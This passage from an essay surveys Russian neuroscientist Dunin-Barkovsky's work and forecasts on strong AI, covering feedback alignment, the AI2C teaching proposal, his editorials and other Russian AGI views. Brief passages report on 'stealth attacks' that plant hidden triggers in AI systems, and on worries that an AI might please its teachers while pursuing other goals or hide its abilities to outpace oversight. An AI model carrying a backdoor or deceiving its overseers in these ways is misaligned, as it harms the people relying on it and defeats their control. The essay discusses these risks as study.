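The network can reach this condition by itself because the forward connections also learn. The feedback pushes hidden activity in the direction set by $B$, and the forward strengths then grow along that activity, so $W$ gradually lines up with $B$. In the simulations, the corrections from the two methods were at first about 90° apart, too far for random feedback to be useful, but the angle soon shrank. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment reached an average error of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation.

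Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, went further and sent the error straight from the output to every hidden layer. His networks did almost as well as backpropagation on two sets of small images, provided they were fully connected, with every neuron in one layer connected to every neuron in the next. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2016) described a more brain-like model. It learned with fixed random feedback, and slightly better with exact copies of the forward connections' strengths, but failed with noisy copies, because the feedback kept changing as the forward strengths changed. A brain that learned its feedback connections would therefore have to do so very well, or slowly enough for the forward connections to adapt.

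These results remove an argument that brains can't use deep learning, but they don't show that brains do use it. All three are computer simulations, and each still needs an error signal and a route that carries it back to the hidden neurons. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov described Lillicrap's work as training without backpropagation, which is true of the exact algorithm, but the error still travels backwards. They also cited later work suggesting that dopamine and other chemical signals could carry out such training in the brain. They conceded that nobody had firmly proved a shared mechanism, though they found it plausible. In the next paragraph, without justifying the stronger claim, they called deep learning the mechanism behind the intelligence of both kinds of network "with a high degree of confidence".

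### Language as the human difference

If all animals with nervous systems learn in this way, the mechanism can't explain why people are so much more intelligent. Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov looked for the difference in language, which Pavlov called the second signal system to distinguish it from the direct sensory signals that animals also use.

They compared brains with computers and assumed that the human brain, at more than twice the size of other primates' brains, has two or three times the computing power. That seems far too little to account for cities and science. But language carries orders of magnitude more information between individuals than any animal signal. It joins many brains into something like a computing cluster, whose members can divide up a mental task and learn what others have seen in distant places or times. Books add a memory of unlimited size. Words also help people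 think alone. The authors concluded that an AI must be fluent in natural language, which over thousands of years has probably accumulated useful features that engineers would struggle to replace.

Their explanation of where language came from is the weak point in the argument. They held that early humans invented it, as later people invented writing, but noted that attempts to teach human language to other species had failed. If apes share our learning mechanism, they should be able to learn language from human teachers. Something about the human brain, whether its size or its design, must make language learnable, and they acknowledged that the human design might be better. Their comparison therefore shows that language matters enormously, but not that a deep learning system becomes human once it has a language channel.

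Kolesnichenko, Shakirov and their colleagues also call language the key condition for AGI. But in the same article they draw on the psychologist Michael Tomasello to argue that social life comes before language, in the form of shared attention, joint action and learning by imitation. On that view, a machine with only words would lack the abilities that language depends on. Language models have since learned fluent language from text without such social experience, which is evidence against making it a precondition for an AI, whatever its role in human evolution.

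### Sputnik and the endless roadmap

Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov gave no year for AGI. They noted that estimates ranged from "it already exists in secret" to "never", and conceded that critics had real grounds to complain of broken promises. They didn't mention Dunin-Barkovsky's 2012 schedule for a brain model by 2021, whose first deadlines had already passed. He returned to the subject in an editorial, *Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI* (2020).

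They cited Sputnik to show that a breakthrough can come much sooner than expected. At the beginning of 1957, they wrote, many "optimistic" forecasts put the first artificial satellite within the next fifty years, and the Soviet Union launched one that October. But Sputnik is a poor example, because the United States had already announced satellite launches for that period. In July 1955 the White House said it would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Within days the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov told reporters in Copenhagen that his country would launch one too.

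The launch shocked the public, so the example supports the modest point that people outside a field can be badly wrong about what is close. But the engineers of 1955 knew what a satellite was, how fast it had to go and roughly what rocket would carry it. For AGI, Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov adopted the definition "an intelligence, which is not weaker than any human intelligence", which they admitted doesn't tell anyone what to build.

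They also argued that following a roadmap to AI would be slow. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had proposed approaching AI in small steps, through a structured series of tasks. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov objected that the list of human abilities has no obvious end. They thought the tasks probably combine a limited number of basic skills in many ways, so solving them one by one would take exponential time. They compared this to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise.

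Suppose there are 20 basic skills and every combination of them makes a task. That gives $2^{20}$ tasks, about a million, and learning one a day would take nearly 2,900 years. But a system that keeps what it learns needs to acquire each skill only once. At one skill a day, that would take 20 days, plus some time to practise combining them. The time grows exponentially with the number of skills only if developers start from scratch on every task, and the shared skills are a reason not to.

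The objection is a fair criticism of a field that builds a separate program for each benchmark, but it is weaker against Mikolov's group, who wanted each step to build on earlier ones. By the authors' own reasoning, a short list of tasks chosen to teach the basic skills would be a good roadmap. The authors reply that nobody knows what the basic skills are, but that is a problem for any plan, including their own.

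### The AI2C proposal

Their alternative was the "Adaptive Integrator of Artificial Intelligence Competences", or AI2C. It begins with a computer that has cameras, microphones, touch sensors, a screen and a speaker. Developers install ready-made AI modules from the code-sharing website GitHub to interpret what the sensors pick up. Shakirov had described the same practice in 2016, when he wrote of downloading trained modules for vision, speech and reasoning and tuning them for a final task.

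Another module, the "Adaptator", learns to adjust the machine's output to fit its teachers' corrections and demands. It uses semi-supervised learning, which combines a limited number of human answers with a larger set of unlabelled data. The machine keeps a lifelong record of its inputs and outputs, and people teach it much as they teach children. Robots that use the same trained network to process their senses can exchange records, because they share a sensory "language". The researchers compared these records to textbooks and hoped for a robotic cultural evolution. Human judges would rank competing systems by intelligence once a year, perhaps at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

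For example, a teacher might pour water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one and ask the machine which glass held more. The speech module turns the question into text, and the vision module detects that the water stood higher in the tall glass. A question-answering module picks the tall glass. The teacher says it is the same water, so the amount hasn't changed. The Adaptator then has to give less weight to height and more to the fact that nobody added or removed any water. The video, answer and correction are recorded, and a second machine with the same vision network trains on them. At the annual contest, a judge rolls a ball of clay into a long sausage and asks whether there is more clay than before.

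A machine that has learned about quantity will say no, but one that has learned to answer "the same" whenever someone pours water will probably fail. Which of these the machine learns depends entirely on how the Adaptator learns. The Adaptator is therefore left with the hardest part of the problem, but the paper doesn't give its learning rule or explain how it would combine modules that different people built for different purposes.

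The authors defended this vagueness by pointing to ImageNet. People labelled photographs of cats without having to define a cat, and the networks learned to recognise cats from those examples. In the same way, teachers could recognise intelligent behaviour without defining it. The comparison is good up to a point, but a photograph can be labelled in seconds, and the networks learned from about 1.2 million of them. A teacher who gave one correction every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need well over a year to supply that many, and most lessons about human life take longer than ten seconds. Shared records would let teachers divide the work.

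Today's language-model agents use human judgement similarly, but in a different order. Developers first train one large network to predict text, which a 2024 Stanford lecture on language processing calls a "universal" pretraining task. They then refine it with examples written by people, human ratings of its answers, and exercises that a computer can mark, such as programming problems. Many agents can also use outside programs and keep notes, somewhat like AI2C's modules and record. But most of their skills come from a single network that learned them together, before any individual teaching. This supports the authors' guess that different tasks share basic skills, and counts against building an intelligence mainly from separate competences.

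There is no sign that AI2C influenced these methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents from human comparisons in 2017, two years before the proposal.

Human teaching also carries a danger that Shakirov had pointed out in 2016. A machine might learn to give its teachers the answers they want while pursuing other goals, as he thought most teenagers do with their parents. AI2C is especially vulnerable because human approval both guides the machine's training and determines whether it counts as intelligent, and the 2019 paper proposes no separate check on the goals it has learned.

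## Statements on strong AI and safety since 2020, and other Russian forecasts

By the end of 2020 Dunin-Barkovsky was presenting AI2C as one of four possible routes to strong AI. He listed them in his editorial for "Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI", a collection of papers in the journal *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*. His co-editors were Alexander Gorban, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, and Timothy Lillicrap, whose work on random feedback he had relied on a year earlier.

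The collection's premise was that since 2008 computers had matched the estimated memory and processing power of the human brain. The editors wanted work aimed directly at human-level AI and invited papers written by such systems. The year 2008 is defensible because that year Roadrunner, an American supercomputer, became the first machine to perform $10^{15}$ calculations a second, which is within the range of published estimates for the brain. But those estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more, so choosing a different one could move the date by a decade. Human-level AI also requires a suitable program, which Rebrain 2045 had failed to produce.

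The four papers that Dunin-Barkowski introduced were much more modest. One improved the way a learning program replays its past experience. Another modelled how brains build up movements and tested the model on a robot and in a virtual fencing game. A third reviewed methods for reducing the number of dimensions in data, and the fourth described how one AI system taught another to detect pedestrians. He admitted that there was little work specifically on human-level AI.

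He nevertheless wrote that the era of strong AI was "imminent", then ended the editorial by calling its prospects "uncertain", with a chance of reaching the goal soon. These statements are hard to reconcile. He also gave no year, so later events can't refute either one, and the forecast isn't much use. The missed deadlines of his 2012 schedule may explain his caution.

He also wanted strong AI "as soon as possible". He wrote that the pandemic had reduced public interest in the subject, but that such stormy times needed more intelligence, whether natural or artificial. He didn't consider whether hurrying might be dangerous.

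### Scaling and new mathematics

Scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power, has gone furthest of his four routes. Dunin-Barkovsky compared it to travelling into a technological "storm". He cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. He also cited the 2020 paper in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could perform many tasks given a few examples in its prompt.

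Sergei Markov, who directs AI technology development at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, described the later progress in *Эпоха разумных систем* (2025), an interview with a Belarusian science magazine. He said developers had turned language models into agents that plan, call outside tools and work through a problem in many steps. Adding data and computing power was still the simplest way to improve them, but he expected the returns to shrink, partly because the supply of digitised data grows more slowly than computing power. The strongest systems of late 2026 still come from this line of work. Their developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

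In his essay, Sutton advises researchers not to build their own theories of the mind into machines. Dunin-Barkovsky's approach, reverse-engineering the brain, comes close to doing that. The editorial doesn't discuss the conflict.

The second route was to combine AI with new mathematics, an approach he credited to Gorban. Much of Gorban's recent work concerns learning from very few examples, and it relies on a surprising property of spaces with many dimensions. An AI system describes each input by a list of $n$ numbers, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Suppose that the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and that the system has just made a mistake on point $\mathbf{x}$. A single artificial neuron can watch for that point by firing whenever an input $\mathbf{y}$ satisfies

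$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The chance that a random point sets it off by accident is at most $e^{-n/8}$. For $N$ other points, the chance of even one false alarm is therefore at most

$$N e^{-n/8}$$

In 10 dimensions the neuron would be useless, because about 6% of all points would set it off. In 200 dimensions it could tell the mistake apart from a billion other points with a 98.6% chance of no false alarm. Developers could then correct an error by adding one neuron, without retraining the whole system. Ivan Tyukin, Gorban and their colleagues used simple filters based on this idea in the pedestrian paper.

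Real data, however, form clusters, so they behave as if they had far fewer dimensions than the list has entries. A neuron that reliably picks out one mistake may also miss the next one of the same kind. The mathematics is sound and has practical uses, but it has not become a separate route to strong AI. The large gains in learning from a few examples came from bigger language models.

### Brain-like learning and human teachers

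The third route was to find out how real neurons might do the work of backpropagation. In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others suggested that feedback connections push neurons' activity towards better values. Each neuron could then learn from the difference between its activity with and without this feedback. Dunin-Barkovsky hoped that deciphering such mechanisms would make AI learn much faster.

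That hasn't happened so far. Developers still train the leading models with ordinary backpropagation, and neuroscientists haven't settled what the brain does instead. Research continues in Dunin-Barkovsky's own community, though. The programme of its conference, Российская нейросетевая ассоциация's *Нейроинформатика-2023* (2023), lists several talks on spiking neural networks that learn by local rules.

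Human teaching, the AI2C route, has a mixed record. Human ratings shape today's models, but Dunin-Barkovsky wanted the teaching to happen in real time, and it doesn't. Kolonin (2024), in *Growth Paths for the Coming Superintelligence*, pointed out that records of users' conversations go into the next round of training, so the model doesn't learn from a conversation while it is happening.

### The editorial of January 2023

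*Frontiers in Neurorobotics* received the editorial for the collection's second volume on 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the editorial didn't mention. In it, Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban were much less hopeful about AGI. They wrote that AI had passed human level in many skills, and that the number was growing almost daily, but that no system had the universal intellect of a human being. They said it was unclear when one would, or what anyone could do to bring it about. They cited two surveys of AI researchers without quoting a date from either.

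They saw slow learning as one of the main obstacles, because people can often learn from one or a few examples. This is odd, since the 2020 editorial had cited the GPT-3 paper, *Language models are few-shot learners*. They could have replied that GPT-3 needed far more training text than any person ever reads, but they didn't discuss this and turned instead to Gorban's mathematics of high dimensions.

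They also saw a "grand modern trend" of returning to the study of the brain, and cited an appeal by Anthony Zador, Yoshua Bengio and others for more research on natural intelligence. They wanted more attention for the cerebellum, which they linked to emotions, rewards, vision and even creative tasks. This was close to the hope behind Rebrain 2045, but they no longer gave a schedule.

The main progress since then has come from language models and owes little to new discoveries about the brain. Engineers could still learn about efficiency from the brain. Markov noted that it runs on only 20 watts, and named brain-like hardware as a possible solution to AI's growing demand for energy.

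The description of AI systems as specialised gadgets is out of date, since a single language model can now write software, translate, answer questions about pictures and operate other programs. Dunin-Barkovsky defines strong AI as an intelligence no weaker than any human's. By that definition it has not clearly arrived, because the best systems still fail at many long jobs that a good professional would finish. But progress since 2020 has been fast enough that his optimism that year now looks more accurate than his doubts in 2022.

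### What he has written about safety

The 2023 editorial contains one sentence on safety, a call for researchers to give it priority "without any doubts". That sentence cites only a paper on "stealth attacks" by Tyukin, Gorban and two others. In such an attack, someone secretly alters an AI system so that it responds to a chosen trigger and otherwise behaves normally. The same geometry applies here, since a neuron that fires for one point and almost no others can be used either to correct a mistake or to hide a back door from testers. This danger is real, but it comes from people who tamper with a system, which is a different problem from an AI system that pursues its own goals against human wishes.

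In the 2020 editorial, Dunin-Barkovsky cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), perhaps the best-known book about losing control of AI, only to support his remark that there were "many objective and subjective reasons" why so few people worked on strong AI. The 2023 editorial describes a simulated battle between teams of AI-controlled tanks, from research on urban defence. He and Gorban commented on the teamwork that emerged but not on military use.

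Dunin-Barkovsky's 2018 review with Shakirov set out both sides of the argument about risk. But there is no known statement by him since 2020 on loss of control, regulation, or how strong AI would affect jobs and power, and no known talk or interview from those years in which he gives a date for AGI. His last documented public role was at the 2023 conference, where he was deputy chair of the programme committee. He chaired the opening session and a round table on the "neuroinformatics of consciousness", whose main speaker was the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin.

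### The Russian AGI community

Other Russians discussed strong AI more regularly. *AGI groups and workshops in Russian* describes a Russian-speaking community of AGI developers that began weekly online seminars in 2020. The seminars were held on Thursday evenings and lasted about two hours, usually with a talk and a discussion. Anton Kolonin, a developer at Novosibirsk State University and the AI project SingularityNET, moderated a joint session with Sberbank on 17 September 2020. Sberbank's researchers spoke about how to measure progress towards AGI, and Markov led a discussion of how to tell that AGI was one "Manhattan Project" away.

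Sberbank also built a research team and computing centre, set up expert councils and supported a book on AGI. David Dubrovsky, a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences who took part in the expert discussions, wrote in *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (2021) that the bank had the leading role in Russian AGI research. He thought that Russia was far behind its competitors and would gain nothing by following them along established paths, so it needed a new kind of breakthrough.

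He looked for that breakthrough in the study of consciousness. The book's authors argued that AGI needn't resemble the human mind, since machines had become superhuman at narrow tasks without human-like qualities. But they also expected an AGI to examine its own thinking and have some image of itself. Dubrovsky replied that these are features of conscious thought. He proposed that philosophers first analyse how such states work and that engineers then build equivalents, even if the machine felt nothing.

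His criticism of the book is fair, because "introspection" is too vague a word to build from. But the breadth of today's language models counts against his larger claim that AGI research needs a theory of consciousness, because their developers achieved that breadth without one. The book also listed three limits of AI systems in 2021: they couldn't adapt to really new conditions, work without an operator, or combine separate abilities into one intelligence. Of these, language models have made the most progress on combining abilities, and agents are now reducing the need for an operator.

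Kolonin defined AGI as the ability to reach complex goals in changing environments with limited resources. In 2024 he objected that language models invent facts, can't easily update what they have learned and store knowledge in a form people can't inspect. He proposed joining neural networks to explicit rules and maps of concepts, and described a project by Sberbank and Novosibirsk State University that combined logic with probabilities. Like the designers of AI2C, he wanted a machine that learns throughout its life, but he trusted readable knowledge more than human teachers.

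Dunin-Barkovsky's documented links to these people come from the Neuroinformatics conference. Kolonin presented a poster there in 2023, and Aleksandr Panov sat on the programme committee with Dunin-Barkovsky that year. The record for *Logical probabilistic biologically inspired cognitive architecture* (2020) lists Panov as a co-editor of the proceedings of the 2020 international AGI conference. There is no documented evidence that Dunin-Barkovsky took part in the AGI seminar, Sberbank's councils or Dubrovsky's programme.

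### Forecasts by other Russians

Russian specialists seldom publish a year for AGI. In Samarkand in August 2025, more than 20 experts discussed how to forecast it, but *The eighth round of the international scientific foresight session on artificial intelligence* (Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, 2025) gives no dates. The title of V. S. Smolin's talk *Что делать в одном шаге от сильного искусственного интеллекта?* ("What to do one step away from strong AI?", 2024) is optimistic but does not specify how long that step will take.

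Sberbank's managers have been more specific. In September 2026 its head, German Gref, said that the next AI models would be declared AGI, according to *Греф подчеркнул, что в будущем не будет «монстра», заменяющего разум человека* (2026) on the Nizhny Novgorod news site В городе N. He expected a bigger breakthrough between the 2030s and the 2040s, when people could use AI as a natural part of their own thinking. Five years earlier, in his preface to the AGI book, he wrote that machines still had to learn how cause and effect work in the world.

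The word "declared" matters here, because Gref's other forecasts suggest he doesn't expect these models to match people at everything. Five days later, Вести's *В Сбере заявили о невозможности замены руководителя искусственным интеллектом* (2026) quoted him as seeing little prospect of AI replacing a company head within ten years. An intelligence no weaker than any human's could presumably run a company, unless law or custom prevented it. Вести's *Греф сравнил искусственный интеллект с ребенком* (2026) reported that in October he called current AI a "baby" with limited potential, since it mostly learns from knowledge people have already accumulated. A month later, РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026) reported him saying AI had made progress in 2026 on a scale not seen in the previous three years.

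In В городе N's *В ближайшие 5–10 лет ИИ станет цифровым исполнителем сложных задач* (2026), his deputy Alexander Vedyakhin expected AI to move from answering requests to planning and completing long tasks by itself within five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. He said this change had already begun: Sberbank's agents were negotiating with suppliers and closing some purchases without staff, and in late 2025 the bank had issued a company loan with no employee involved. His dates therefore look late for the technology itself, and make more sense as an estimate of how long ordinary companies will take to adopt it. By his figures, 20–30% of Russian companies were introducing AI, but only a handful had agents that produced a measurable profit.

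Dunin-Barkovsky's 2012 date was for a working model of the brain, whereas Sberbank's managers, who have AI services to sell, forecast useful products and don't care whether they resemble a brain.

Russians disagree about control as well. Markov called an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people, unrealisable. He pointed out that physics limits computing, so intelligence can't grow for ever, but those limits are very distant. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, that would match the speed of some 7,000 Roadrunner supercomputers. His points about scarce data and energy are better reasons to expect slower growth, but they don't rule out an explosion either, and AI already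 does part of the work of developing its successors.

Markov considers it dangerous to slow AI down, because people would then face other disasters with less intelligence to help them. He compares a general law on AI to a law on matrix multiplication and prefers rules for particular uses, along with industry self-regulation. Many in the AGI community also opposed restrictions. In *From GPT to AGI*, Kolonin (2023) reported an anonymous poll on whether to ban networks smarter than GPT-4. "Bans won't help" got 30% and "no bans are needed" 24%, while only 4% chose a ban because robots would kill everyone. All the poll's percentages together add up to more than 100, so people could probably choose several answers, and the voters were whoever happened to follow the channel that ran it.

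Yulia Tseshkovskaya, an adviser to the PIR Center, a Russian institute for security studies, took the opposite view at a seminar in December 2025. In remarks published by PIR Center (2025), she warned that a system might hide that it had surpassed people and then improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Shakirov had raised a similar worry about hidden intentions in 2016, but there is no evidence that Dunin-Barkovsky shared it.
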